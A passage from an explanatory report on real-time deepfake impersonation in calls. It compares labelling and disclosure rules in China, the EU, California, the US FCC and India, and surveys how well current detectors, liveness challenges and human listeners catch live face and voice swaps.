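Article 13 of the draft would require the words "digital human" to stay on display throughout, wherever the figure appears. For calls, this would improve on a label that can disappear after two seconds. But the draft covers services offered to the public, and an altered video of a real face may not count as a figure that exists in a "non-physical" world. On 5 August 2026, Chen (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, was still urging the government to put the draft into effect.

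Another set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI that imitates a person's character and offers continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples. Providers must tell users clearly that they are interacting with AI, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The rules also forbid providers from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, as Guo (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*.

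These rules would cover an AI companion that talks to its user by video. They probably would not cover a fraudster who uses a fake face to conduct a romance himself, because the victim is talking to a person. The rules also exclude customer service and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they probably would not cover an AI-generated chief financial officer that discusses only payments.

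### Enforcement against posts, accounts and apps

On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced its first major action over missing labels, penalising 13,421 accounts and removing more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, lists WeChat among the platforms. WeChat carries both public posts and private calls, but the reports mention only accounts and content, not calls.

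On 28 April, the CAC turned its enforcement to companies that make AI tools. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC found violations by three apps, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI. The measures included formal warnings, correction orders and interviews with the regulator. This type of enforcement is the most relevant to a hosted face swap because it addresses labelling at the service that creates the content.

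Later totals are larger but harder to interpret. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written summary from an incident database, reports that China removed more than 98,000 accounts for missing labels. In September, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported action against 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. That campaign also covered misinformation, violence and content harmful to minors, and the totals do not show how many cases involved labels.

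Impersonation can bring penalties even when the content is labelled. In 2025, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, banned more than 1,000 accounts that used AI to impersonate Yu Donglai, a public figure, for marketing. According to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025), regulators in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains. None of these reports describes a penalty for a missing label on a private call. Regulators can search public posts for violations long after publication, but a call normally leaves nothing to search.

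### The fake officer calls Shanghai

If the employee in the example call worked in Shanghai, the impostor would still run the face and voice software on his own computer. He offers no service to anyone, so he does not fit the definition of a provider. The standard supports this interpretation, because it defines a provider as someone who offers AI generation to the public. He may not count as a "user" either, since the 2022 provisions define users as people who use deep synthesis services, and a program on his own computer arguably isn't a service.

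How the rules apply to the program's developer is less certain. The provisions give some duties to "technical supporters" of a deep synthesis service, but the developer of a free program that runs at home may not be supporting any service. A seller such as Haotian AI, which sets up and updates its software for customers, looks more like a provider, though Chinese regulators would have trouble enforcing the rules against a business run over Telegram.

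The meeting app receives a live picture with no metadata. If Article 6 of the Measures applied to private calls, the notice for suspected content would be its most useful part, because a platform can detect traces of AI without the impostor's cooperation. But the article expressly requires platforms to check only metadata, and leaves open how hard they must look for other traces. The employee would therefore probably see no notice, and would not find that strange.

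The impersonation is still illegal. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on 7 September 2026 that bar anyone from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable copy of another person's face or voice without consent. Since creating the copy is enough, the real officer would not have to show that a private call counts as distribution. He could sue, but he would first have to identify the impostor. No provider checked the impostor's identity or logged his face swap, so the police would have to start with the meeting account and the bank account that received the money.

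## European, American and Indian disclosure rules applied to calls

The European Union's AI Act puts a disclosure duty on the person who uses a face swap as well as on the company that supplies it. An impostor who runs the software on his own computer, and so probably falls outside China's labelling rules, can therefore break European ones. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains three duties that matter for calls:

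- Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system that talks with people to design it so that they know they are talking to an AI.
- Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates or alters sound, pictures, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark.
- Article 50(4) requires the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, to disclose a deepfake to the people who see or hear it.

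The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the fullest account of how these duties apply. They are meant to guide the national regulators who enforce the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A person behind a false face, or a machine that speaks for itself

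Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction between a person and an AI system. The guidelines exclude cases in which another person passes on the AI's output. A caller who uses a swapped face and a converted voice chooses every word himself, so the person he calls is interacting with him, and Article 50(1) does not require the software's provider to disclose the AI. The same is probably true of a fraudster who types his replies for a synthetic voice to read out.

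An AI agent that conducts the conversation itself must announce that it is an AI by the start of the call. For voice calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement, which a tone can accompany but not replace. One clear notice will usually be enough, but the Commission suggests reminders in longer conversations where appropriate, and considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companionship. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, and must say that it is an AI when asked. If an employee suspected that her chief financial officer was a commercial voice agent and asked, an agent that complied with the Act would have to tell her that it was an AI.

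A voice agent supervised by a human still has this duty. The Commission exempts only replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main person in the conversation. Nobody can review each spoken reply at the pace of a call, so a supervised agent would almost always have to say that it is an AI.

The other two duties apply no matter who chooses the words. The guidelines require a machine-readable mark for alterations such as face replacement and realistic speech in a specific person's voice. They do not require one for background blurring, noise removal, or a custom synthetic voice that lets a person with a disability communicate.

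The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered audio, images or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. A real chief financial officer who sent his own avatar to a meeting would therefore have to disclose it.

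Article 50(4) does not limit the duty to disclose deepfakes to published material. The neighbouring duty for AI-written text applies only to text that informs the public, and the Commission excludes private correspondence from it. This difference suggests that the deepfake duty covers a private call between two people.

| Call | Say it is an AI | Mark the output | Disclose a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
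| A lifelike AI agent answers for a company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee wears another person's face in a work meeting | No | Yes | Yes |
| A teenager swaps faces to amuse a friend | No | Yes | No |
| A caller blurs the background and filters out noise | No | No | No |

The teenager has no duty to disclose because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The provider of the face-swapping software must still mark its output.

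### What the real-time exemption covers

Point 88 of the guidelines allows an exemption for some real-time content. A provider may be excused from marking if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system generates the content in real time.
2. The content is ephemeral, and people consume it immediately.
3. Nobody records it, stores it or passes it on.
4. Marking is not technically feasible.
5. The people exposed to the content know that AI generated or manipulated it, for instance from a notice at the start of the session.

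The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, and point 88 does not mention calls. Point 88 is in the chapter on Article 50(2) and concerns only the machine-readable mark, so an AI agent on a call must still disclose that it is AI, and a deployer must still disclose a deepfake.

A face or voice altered during a call is real-time content that people consume immediately. Point 88 probably covers a face swap on a real performer, because the notice it requires covers manipulated content too. A strict reader could still exclude the swap, since point 88 refers to "content generation" and the guidelines elsewhere use "manipulation" for changes to existing material.

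The ban on recording is a bigger obstacle. Many meeting services let participants record, and the supplier of a separate face-swapping program cannot control what they do.

Providers would also find it hard to argue that watermarking synthetic voices is technically infeasible. Watermarks for live speech already exist, and the Commission judges feasibility by the technology available, not by what a particular company can afford. A provider would have a better case for leaving out signed metadata, because a WebRTC stream has no standard place for it.

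No impersonation meets the condition that people know about the AI. To meet it, the supplier of a separate face-swapping program would have to put the notice in the picture itself.

The exemption might therefore apply to a meeting service that offers avatars, if the service prevents recording, shows everyone a notice and can prove that marking is impossible. A face-swapping program designed to work with any calling app does not qualify.

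### Marks and notices under the Code of Practice

Companies can show they comply with Article 50(2) and 50(4) by signing a voluntary code, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask providers to mark most audio, pictures and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They consider neither sufficient by itself, particularly for content that can spread online.

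The metadata requirement applies only if the data format supports metadata, so a live call would need only the watermark. If the same program saved the altered video as a file, the file would need both the watermark and the metadata.

The Code also asks that marks survive common processing, as far as technically feasible. It lists recompression, noise removal, voice enhancement, time stretching, and playback through a loudspeaker into another microphone, among others. Most of these can happen on a call, although the list omits packet loss. A provider could still argue that marks cannot feasibly survive some of the listed processing, such as the newest kinds of voice enhancement.

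Signatories must also offer a detector, normally free of charge, as a public specification, software or an online service. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. One option is a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. A calling app could then look for the signpost first, instead of running every vendor's detector throughout the call.

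The Code only encourages signatories to get their detectors into communication platforms. The Commission's guidelines require a detection result to be shown by the time a person decides to check, but an employee who suspects nothing will not check.

Deployers who sign the Code must show an icon with the letters "AI" at the start of a deepfake video, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Bontcheva and colleagues cite live content as a reason to repeat the icon, because people may start watching at different moments. They encourage deployers to keep it on screen throughout. China's standard requires a label for only two seconds at the beginning of a video.

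For audio-only content, the deployer must begin with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. If the audio is live or long, the deployer must also add reminders, which may be tones, at regular intervals where appropriate. If the listener has a screen, as on a smartphone, the icon should appear there too.

The rules are looser for deepfakes used only within a closed professional setting, such as staff training. The notice can then be in the software's interface or in the room, as long as people receive it beforehand. A company could use this option for an avatar of its chief executive at an internal meeting.

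The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the provider section and 192 to the deployer section. The signatories include Microsoft, OpenAI, the avatar company Synthesia and the voice company Resemble AI. Neither Runway nor ElevenLabs is listed. They may comply by other means, but would have to show regulators that those means are adequate.

### The end of the grace period

In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give providers of systems on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking duty. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) points out that this delay never applied to systems released on or after 2 August, or to deployers, who have had to disclose deepfakes since August.

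The period ended on schedule, as Jarovsky (2026) confirmed that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. According to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Poland's AI enforcement office has operated since 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The EU's common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

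### Is the impostor a deployer?

The exemption for personal use does not cover career fraudsters. It applies only to use that is both personal and non-professional, and the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit as professional. A person who makes a living from impersonation therefore counts as a deployer, as does a ring that employs people to do it.

It is less clear whether the duty to label applies to somebody who commits a single fraud, because the guidelines do not discuss fraud in this context. The better view is that it does, since posing as a company's officer in a business meeting to obtain a payment is not a "purely personal" activity, however rarely he does it. He could argue that one theft is not a regular source of income. If a court agreed, he would not have to label the call, but the criminal law would still apply.

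Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see or hear the output. It therefore covers an impostor who calls an employee in Frankfurt from outside the EU.

Article 50 does not require the calling app to label or look for deepfakes. Under point 16 of the guidelines, companies that only transmit or disseminate other people's AI content are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but does not claim that the Act requires it. An app that offers its own face-swapping effect is in a different position because it is the provider of that effect.

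Some live deepfakes will lawfully carry no notice, because Article 50 exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. This could include an undercover officer who joins a fraud ring's video call with a synthetic face.

### Open-source systems and open components

Article 50 has no general exemption for free and open-source software, so its transparency duties apply to a complete AI system released under an open licence. FaceFusion and DeepFaceLive are complete programs, so each is probably a system rather than a component. Each developer would be a provider if their program counts as being on the EU market, which it can even if it is free.

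Article 50 places no duties on developers of open components, such as models and tools that are not AI systems by themselves, although the Commission encourages them to build in marks. A developer could therefore publish the trained weights of a face-swapping model and leave someone else to write the program that runs them. A fraudster with moderate skills could write that program for his own use, and no provider would then mark the output.

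In comments on an earlier draft of the Code, the human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) warned that motivated disinformation actors faced "zero friction". It proposed that developers mark base models during training, that people who train them further preserve the marks where feasible, and that hosting sites ensure the models they distribute keep or gain a mark. The final Code encourages model-level marking but does not require it.

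The Code is also more lenient with open releases. Most signatories must forbid users from tampering with metadata marks, but providers of open-source systems need only include a note about good practice in the documentation. The Code also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys for software that runs locally. This is realistic, since users can extract a key from a program on their own computers, but it makes a signature from such a program weak evidence of who made the content.

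Companies that repackage free tools have no such leeway. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing generative system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. Haotian AI, which probably built its product from open-source parts, would have to mark its output if it sold to customers in the EU.

### California, the FCC and India

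**California's AI Transparency Act**, amended in 2025, takes effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound their systems create, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The Act does not exempt private calls, so a hosted avatar service of that size would have to mark what it sends into one. It is less clear whether a face swap needs the hidden disclosure, because that requirement covers content the system "created", while the optional visible disclosure covers content "created or altered".

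From January 2027, the California law also bars websites from knowingly offering for download generative systems that do not add the required disclosures. This is close to what WITNESS wanted from hosting sites in Europe, and it could affect free face-swapping programs. The law's separate duties for large social media and messaging platforms cover content they distribute to users, and probably do not apply to private two-way calls.

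The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice on a call to a mobile or home phone. The ruling covers private calls, including those in which an AI agent converses with the person who answers. It is unclear whether the ruling covers a live person speaking through a voice converter, because the law targets artificial and prerecorded voices rather than live callers. The law probably doesn't cover video meetings in internet apps, which are not telephone calls in the ordinary sense.

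**India's amended IT rules**, in force since 20 February 2026, regulate "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic sound or pictures created or altered by computer. Online services that provide tools for making it must label the output prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar marker. Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare such content and must check the declarations. The platform duties apply to what users display, upload or publish, so they probably do not cover a private two-way call. The duty on tool providers has no such express limit, so a hosted face-swapping service may have to label the video it supplies for a call. The rules do not cover a program that runs entirely on the user's computer, because it is not an online service.

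### Can disclosure law reach a fraudster?

The Commission names impersonation and fraud among the risks that Article 50 should reduce. Critics can answer that no fraudster will add a label that would ruin the fraud. Fraudsters already risk prison for the theft, so a possible fine for the missing label would do little more to deter them.

Defenders of the rules can accept this and still argue that the rules influence suppliers. A company that hosts voices or avatars can be identified and fined, and it has legitimate customers to lose, so the threat of a fine can make it mark its output. Like default marks in general, these marks would catch some careless fraudsters but would not affect an impostor who uses a local program that doesn't add them.

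Disclosure rules also let regulators punish callers when fraud is hard to prove. If an employee becomes suspicious and hangs up before the caller mentions money, a prosecutor may struggle to show what the caller wanted. Regulators don't have to prove intent to penalize a missing deepfake notice, and anyone affected can complain to them. The complainant would still need evidence of the call, such as a recording, and someone would have to identify the caller.

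The penalties are heavier for large companies than for the sellers who serve criminals. Regulators can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. Even if the roughly $4 million that Haotian AI's wallet has received since October 2023 had all come in one year, 3% would be about $120,000, the price of 60 annual subscriptions. An order to withdraw the product would hurt the seller more, if a regulator could enforce it.

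### The officer without an icon

Suppose the employee in the example call works in Frankfurt and the impostor makes his living from fraud. Article 50(1) does not apply, because she is talking to a human. The developer of the impostor's face-swapping program may have had a duty to mark its output, but he can use an older version that adds no marking, or remove the marking. Article 50(4) does apply to him, so he should show an icon beside the officer's face and disclose that the voice is altered. He does neither, and the calling app has no duty to detect the omission.

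A fraudster who uses a synthetic likeness on a call without the required disclosure could be fined for the omission as well as sentenced for fraud, if the police find him. That possible fine does not protect the victim during the call. An honest chief financial officer who sent an avatar to the same meeting would also have to label it, so a caller in Frankfurt who displays the disclosure icon is probably not a fraudster.

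## Detecting a fake during the call

The employee's calling app can look for a fake in two ways without relying on the impostor's software, though both methods make mistakes. Passive detection analyses the incoming picture and sound for traces that synthesis leaves by accident, unlike a watermark, which somebody has to add. A liveness challenge asks the caller to do something that is easy for a real person, such as turning his head, but that a synthesis system may get wrong or finish late.

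A detector gives each call a score, and the app gives a warning when the score is above a threshold. Two measures describe how well these scores separate fake calls from genuine ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine call, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and lower is better.

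### What a swapped face gives away

Besides the flicker and edge errors described earlier, a face swap can leave facial skin that does not match the neck. Some detectors look for biological signs instead, such as the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat.

Other detectors check whether the speaker's lips match the sound, for instance whether they close on "p", "b" and "m". This works best against dubbed clips. In a live face swap, the software copies the impostor's mouth movements as he speaks, so the lips match his words unless the picture and voice arrive at different times. A wireless headset can cause the same mismatch on a genuine call.

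Video detectors learn from example fakes and often do badly on fakes made with software that didn't produce those examples. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well programs and people spot fakes, using an older collection of fake clips for the video test. According to the University of Florida (2026), where the researchers work, the programs were up to 97% accurate on still pictures of faces but no better than chance on video. People were right about two-thirds of the time on video.

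Three of six public deepfake detectors tested in October 2026 seem to measure how inhuman a face looks, which would not help against a good swap. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) compared the detectors' scores on camera footage of a physical robot whose lips move with speech and on a synthesised video of the same robot speaking the same sentences. When set to flag 5% of real human faces in a standard test set, the detectors flagged between 4.4% and 99.9% of the frames showing the physical robot. When the researchers hid everything except the face, three detectors gave the filmed robot a higher "fake" score than the synthesised one.

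Chen and Xu's control test with human faces is more relevant to ordinary calls. They cropped, resized and re-encoded videos of real people in the same way as the robot footage, and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to between 6.7% and 14.7%, depending on the detector. A media server also resizes and re-encodes video. Only two of the six detectors could process a frame within 33 ms on an ordinary processor, although an app could check only some of the frames.

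The researchers also tried three programs designed to spot masks and screens held up to a camera. One flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also 14% of the re-encoded human frames. The other two missed the robot completely in one of the recordings. Today's robot faces are obviously not human, so the experiment cannot show whether a lifelike one would pass.

### Where the caller is looking

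The employee's app can compare the caller's gaze with the picture it is sending him, which should be on his screen. People tend to watch the other person's face while listening and look away more while speaking. A face swap can disturb this pattern because it redraws the eyes.

Kohler and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 with 47 volunteers, who each talked to a member of the research team by video, usually for about 11 minutes. They then applied two kinds of face swap to the recordings and trained a detector on the estimated gaze and on who was speaking. The detector was 82% accurate overall. The data contained two fakes for every genuine recording, so always answering "fake" would have been 67% accurate unless the researchers rebalanced the data. The detector was 99% accurate on the single-photograph swap but only 73% accurate on DeepFaceLive, the more convincing tool.

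The detector needs about a minute of video before it can give its first result. Estimating the gaze took another 90 seconds for each minute of video, so on the researchers' computer the detector would have fallen behind a live call. The estimate was off by an average of 42 millimetres on the screen, and even slight glare on glasses made it very inaccurate. An impostor on a real call might also move the meeting window to a second monitor.

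### Voices after the phone network

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the signs that voice detectors look for, including an odd balance of frequencies, unstable pitch and traces left by the software that turns a model's output into sound. Much of this evidence lies in the high frequencies that telephone networks remove. *SONAR* (2025) describes a detector whose equal error rate rose from about 6% when sound was sampled 16,000 times a second to about 50% when it was sampled 4,000 times. The lower rate is a harsher condition than a phone call, which normally uses 8,000.

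In *SENTRY*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) simulated a telephone line sampled 8,000 times a second and measured an equal error rate of 5.05%, compared with 1.25% on wideband sound. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so bandwidth may not explain the whole gap. In both, the detector had trained on every generator it faced, which makes the task easier than on a real call.

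The most realistic test for internet calls is *RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers played real and synthetic speech through a virtual audio device into seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded it on a second computer. A detector trained on the original files had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.42% on original speech but 13.79% on speech that had passed through the apps. Training on matched pairs of original and transmitted speech reduced the EER on transmitted speech to 6.77%. Detectors of the same kind trained on eight existing public datasets instead had EERs of 34% to 49% on the transmitted speech.

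New generators cause detectors at least as much trouble as the network does. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%, and five did about as well as guessing or worse. No detector had an EER below 41% on speech from Seed-VC, which does voice conversion, the technique the impostor in the example call uses.

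Detectors can do much better when their makers keep them up to date. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for an in-house detector trained partly on private data, in a test with 138 synthesis systems. But Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, and the test used published recordings rather than calls.

Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors misclassify real speech after a neural codec has compressed it, and that one common training method makes this worse. An honest caller on a poor connection could therefore trigger a warning if the calling app used such a codec. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a small set of vocal-tract measurements whose error hardly changes from one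 codec to another, but these measurements are less accurate than full detectors. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a forensic study, concludes that a detector's score is usable only after the detector has been validated under the conditions of the case. An employer would therefore need to test the detector on its own meeting app.

Another approach measures pauses rather than sound quality. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) studied AI assistants that answer the phone for people. The assistants left much shorter gaps between words than people did, and timing alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.952. However, the AI calls apparently came from a single product. The method might expose a fully generated avatar, but it would probably miss a person using a voice converter, which normally keeps the speaker's own pauses.

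### Asking the caller to move

Face-swapping software uses anchor points on the face to position the new one. Fortune (2022) explained that turning the head 90 degrees hides half of these points, so the profile may blur or warp. When a hand passes across the face, the software also has to identify the hand's pixels and leave them unchanged. In the same article, the researcher Yisroel Mirsky compared asking callers to perform such actions to the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to stop bots. GOTCHA (2024) developed this approach into a systematic set of challenges for video calls.

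In October 2026, Firc and colleagues published a test of challenges against current deepfake tools. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions: 36 genuine, 36 using DeepFaceLive and 36 using FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then received five to nine random gesture requests. A passive detector that had never trained on either tool scored the video throughout. It reached an AUC of 0.878 on the still segments alone and 0.988 on the segments with movement.

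Head turns and combined gestures seemed to help most, and smiles and other expressions hardly at all, but six people are too few to rank gestures reliably. Covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840, perhaps because the program has a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. The paid program Haotian AI also kept working with a hand over the nose. Challenges that worked against the tools of 2022 may therefore need replacing.

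The complete system, which also required callers to finish each gesture in time, classified 94.4% of sessions correctly. It accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). All the volunteers sat in diffuse daylight in front of a camera fixed at high resolution, and the researchers left out sessions in which somebody ran out of time. Honest callers in poor light or on bad connections would probably be rejected more often.

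Other challenges change the light instead of asking for a gesture. The app can flash colours on the caller's screen, and a real face close to the screen should change colour at the same moment. A generated face may respond wrongly or late. But daylight can hide the effect, and the impostor's software can tint the face to match. Chen and Xu mention a related method that makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the blur on his face fits the movement. They expect a realistic robot to pass this test and ordinary challenges, since it is a solid object in front of a real camera, but they have not tested that.

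### When the delay disappears

Some challenges depend entirely on timing. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes showing a dot that moves unpredictably across the screen while its brightness changes. A real eye follows the dot after about 150 ms, and the pupil reacts to the change in brightness after about 290 ms. If a fake needs extra time to render each frame, both responses come late.

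Kably tested this only in simulation, in July 2026, with 10,000 trials per condition and reaction times taken from earlier research. The simulation included no human participants or real deepfakes. The table shows the AUC for different rendering delays.

| Rendering delay | One round | Five rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| 10 ms | 0.541 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| 25 ms | 0.717 | 0.902 | 0.966 |
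| 50 ms | 0.947 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a delay of 25 ms, ten rounds make a weak test a strong one, but with no delay they add nothing. A simple model shows why. Suppose that genuine and fake scores follow bell curves of equal width. Averaging M independent rounds narrows both curves by a factor of √M and leaves the distance between their centres unchanged, so

AUC after M rounds = Φ(√M × Φ⁻¹(AUC after one round))

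Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For an AUC of 0.717, Φ⁻¹ is 0.574. Multiplying by √10 gives 1.815, and Φ(1.815) is 0.965, almost exactly the simulated result. For an AUC of 0.5, Φ⁻¹ is zero, so multiplying it by √M still gives zero.

Real callers would be harder to separate than simulated ones because the calculation requires independent rounds. Normal pupils take between 230 and 357 ms to react, a range five times as wide as the 25 ms delay, and somebody with slow pupils is slow in every round, so repeating the test would not average out this difference. Kably raises the same problem for attackers, whose hardware may be consistently fast or slow. The proposal also assumes a fast infrared camera. An ordinary webcam takes a picture only every 33 ms, and the network adds a varying delay.

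Current face swaps still add a measurable delay, which Firc and colleagues recorded as an extra second. But timing alone gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session, partly because people also vary in how quickly they follow instructions. To pass a timing check, an impostor therefore only has to appear no slower than an honest caller with a bad connection.

### What people notice

People are mediocre judges of recorded fakes. In the listening study by Müller and Choong, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments and correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips but only 64.1% of the real ones. In a similar study in 2021, the figures were 72.9% and 72.7%, so listeners now distrust genuine speech more without being better at catching fakes. If an employee were as accurate as these listeners, her suspicion would only double the odds that a voice was fake (71.2% divided by 35.9%, the share of real clips that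 listeners called fake).

Recognising a particular person is no easier. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named and accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. An employee who talks to her chief financial officer every day may do better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of friends and partners in much more detail than those of strangers.

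People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a video correctly. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) were right about 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both. Brief training may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

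These experiments used recordings, and the participants knew that some might be fake. A live conversation gives an employee more clues, such as what the caller knows, but she is also busy, possibly under pressure, and not looking for a fake. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners did worse than chance on short openings of scam calls, and the researchers caution that results might differ in a live call.

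### A thousand false alarms for every fake

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Let p be the share of calls that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector catches (its sensitivity) and a the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags. Then

false alarms per fake caught = (1 − p) × a / (p × s)

Suppose one call in 100,000 is fake, and a detector catches 99% of fakes but also flags 1% of genuine calls. In ten million calls, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes and flag about 100,000 genuine calls, or roughly 1,000 for every fake caught. A company with 10,000 calls a day would face one fake every ten days but get about 100 false warnings daily, so its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

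This changes if the company checks only risky calls, such as those that include a request to pay a new account. Suppose one honest call in 1,000 includes such a request and every fake does. If one call in 100,000 is fake, the company checks that call and about 100 honest ones. The table applies these numbers to the imaginary detector and to three results from the experiments above.

| Detector | False alarms per fake caught, all calls | Risky calls only |
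|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, 99% sensitivity and 1% false alarms | 1,010 | 1 |
| Voice, retrained on app audio (Xue and colleagues) | 7,300 | 7 |
| Gesture challenges (Firc and colleagues) | 11,400 | 11 |
| Best ready-made voice detector (Sharma and Wang) | 40,800 | 41 |

The company in the example would make only about ten risky calls a day, so even the gesture challenges would wrongly reject about one honest caller a day. That is tolerable if the company responds by calling back on a known number. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the company would miss more fakes.

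It is hard to decide when a call becomes risky. In the Arup case, further instructions came by instant message after the meeting, so an app that waited for a spoken request for money might never have run a check. Linking the check to the payment system would catch such a request, but only after the call had ended. The app could keep a passive score from each meeting for a few days, but it would have to analyse everyone's face and voice in case someone later asked for money.

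### Honest callers who fail the test

Some people cannot complete a challenge. A blind caller may not see the instruction, and someone with a stiff neck or limited use of their arms may not finish the gesture in time. Firc and colleagues tested nobody older than 51. Kohler and colleagues warn that gaze tracking could also wrongly flag people as deepfakes if they have a squint, or social differences that affect where they look. A company that uses challenges therefore needs an equally quick alternative, such as a callback, that people can use without having to explain a disability.

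A correct detection can also be unfair. A good detector will flag every sentence that a person with motor neurone disease speaks through a synthetic voice, and may flag a colleague whose filter only softens his appearance. Lawful synthetic voices are already common on some phone lines. In a random sample of 1,000 calls placed by a company's voice agent, Kumar and colleagues found that an AI assistant had answered 69, or 6.9%. If the same share of a company's callers used synthetic voices lawfully and one call in 100,000 were a fraud, a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag 6,900 lawful voices for every impostor. The ratio would be lower in video meetings, where few colleagues use synthetic voices today. A company could register employees who rely on synthetic voices, but an impostor could then pose as one of them.

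Challenging a superior is also awkward because asking a chief financial officer to put a hand over his face implies that he may be a criminal. An impostor can exploit an employee's reluctance by acting offended or pleading urgency. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends that leaders explicitly encourage staff to verify sensitive requests. Verification would be easier still if the app automatically issued the challenge for every request above a certain sum, since nobody would have to accuse anyone. The paper also advises asking spontaneous questions, which would expose prerecorded video like the clips police described in the Arup case, but an impostor who is speaking live can answer them.

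### The fake officer turns his head

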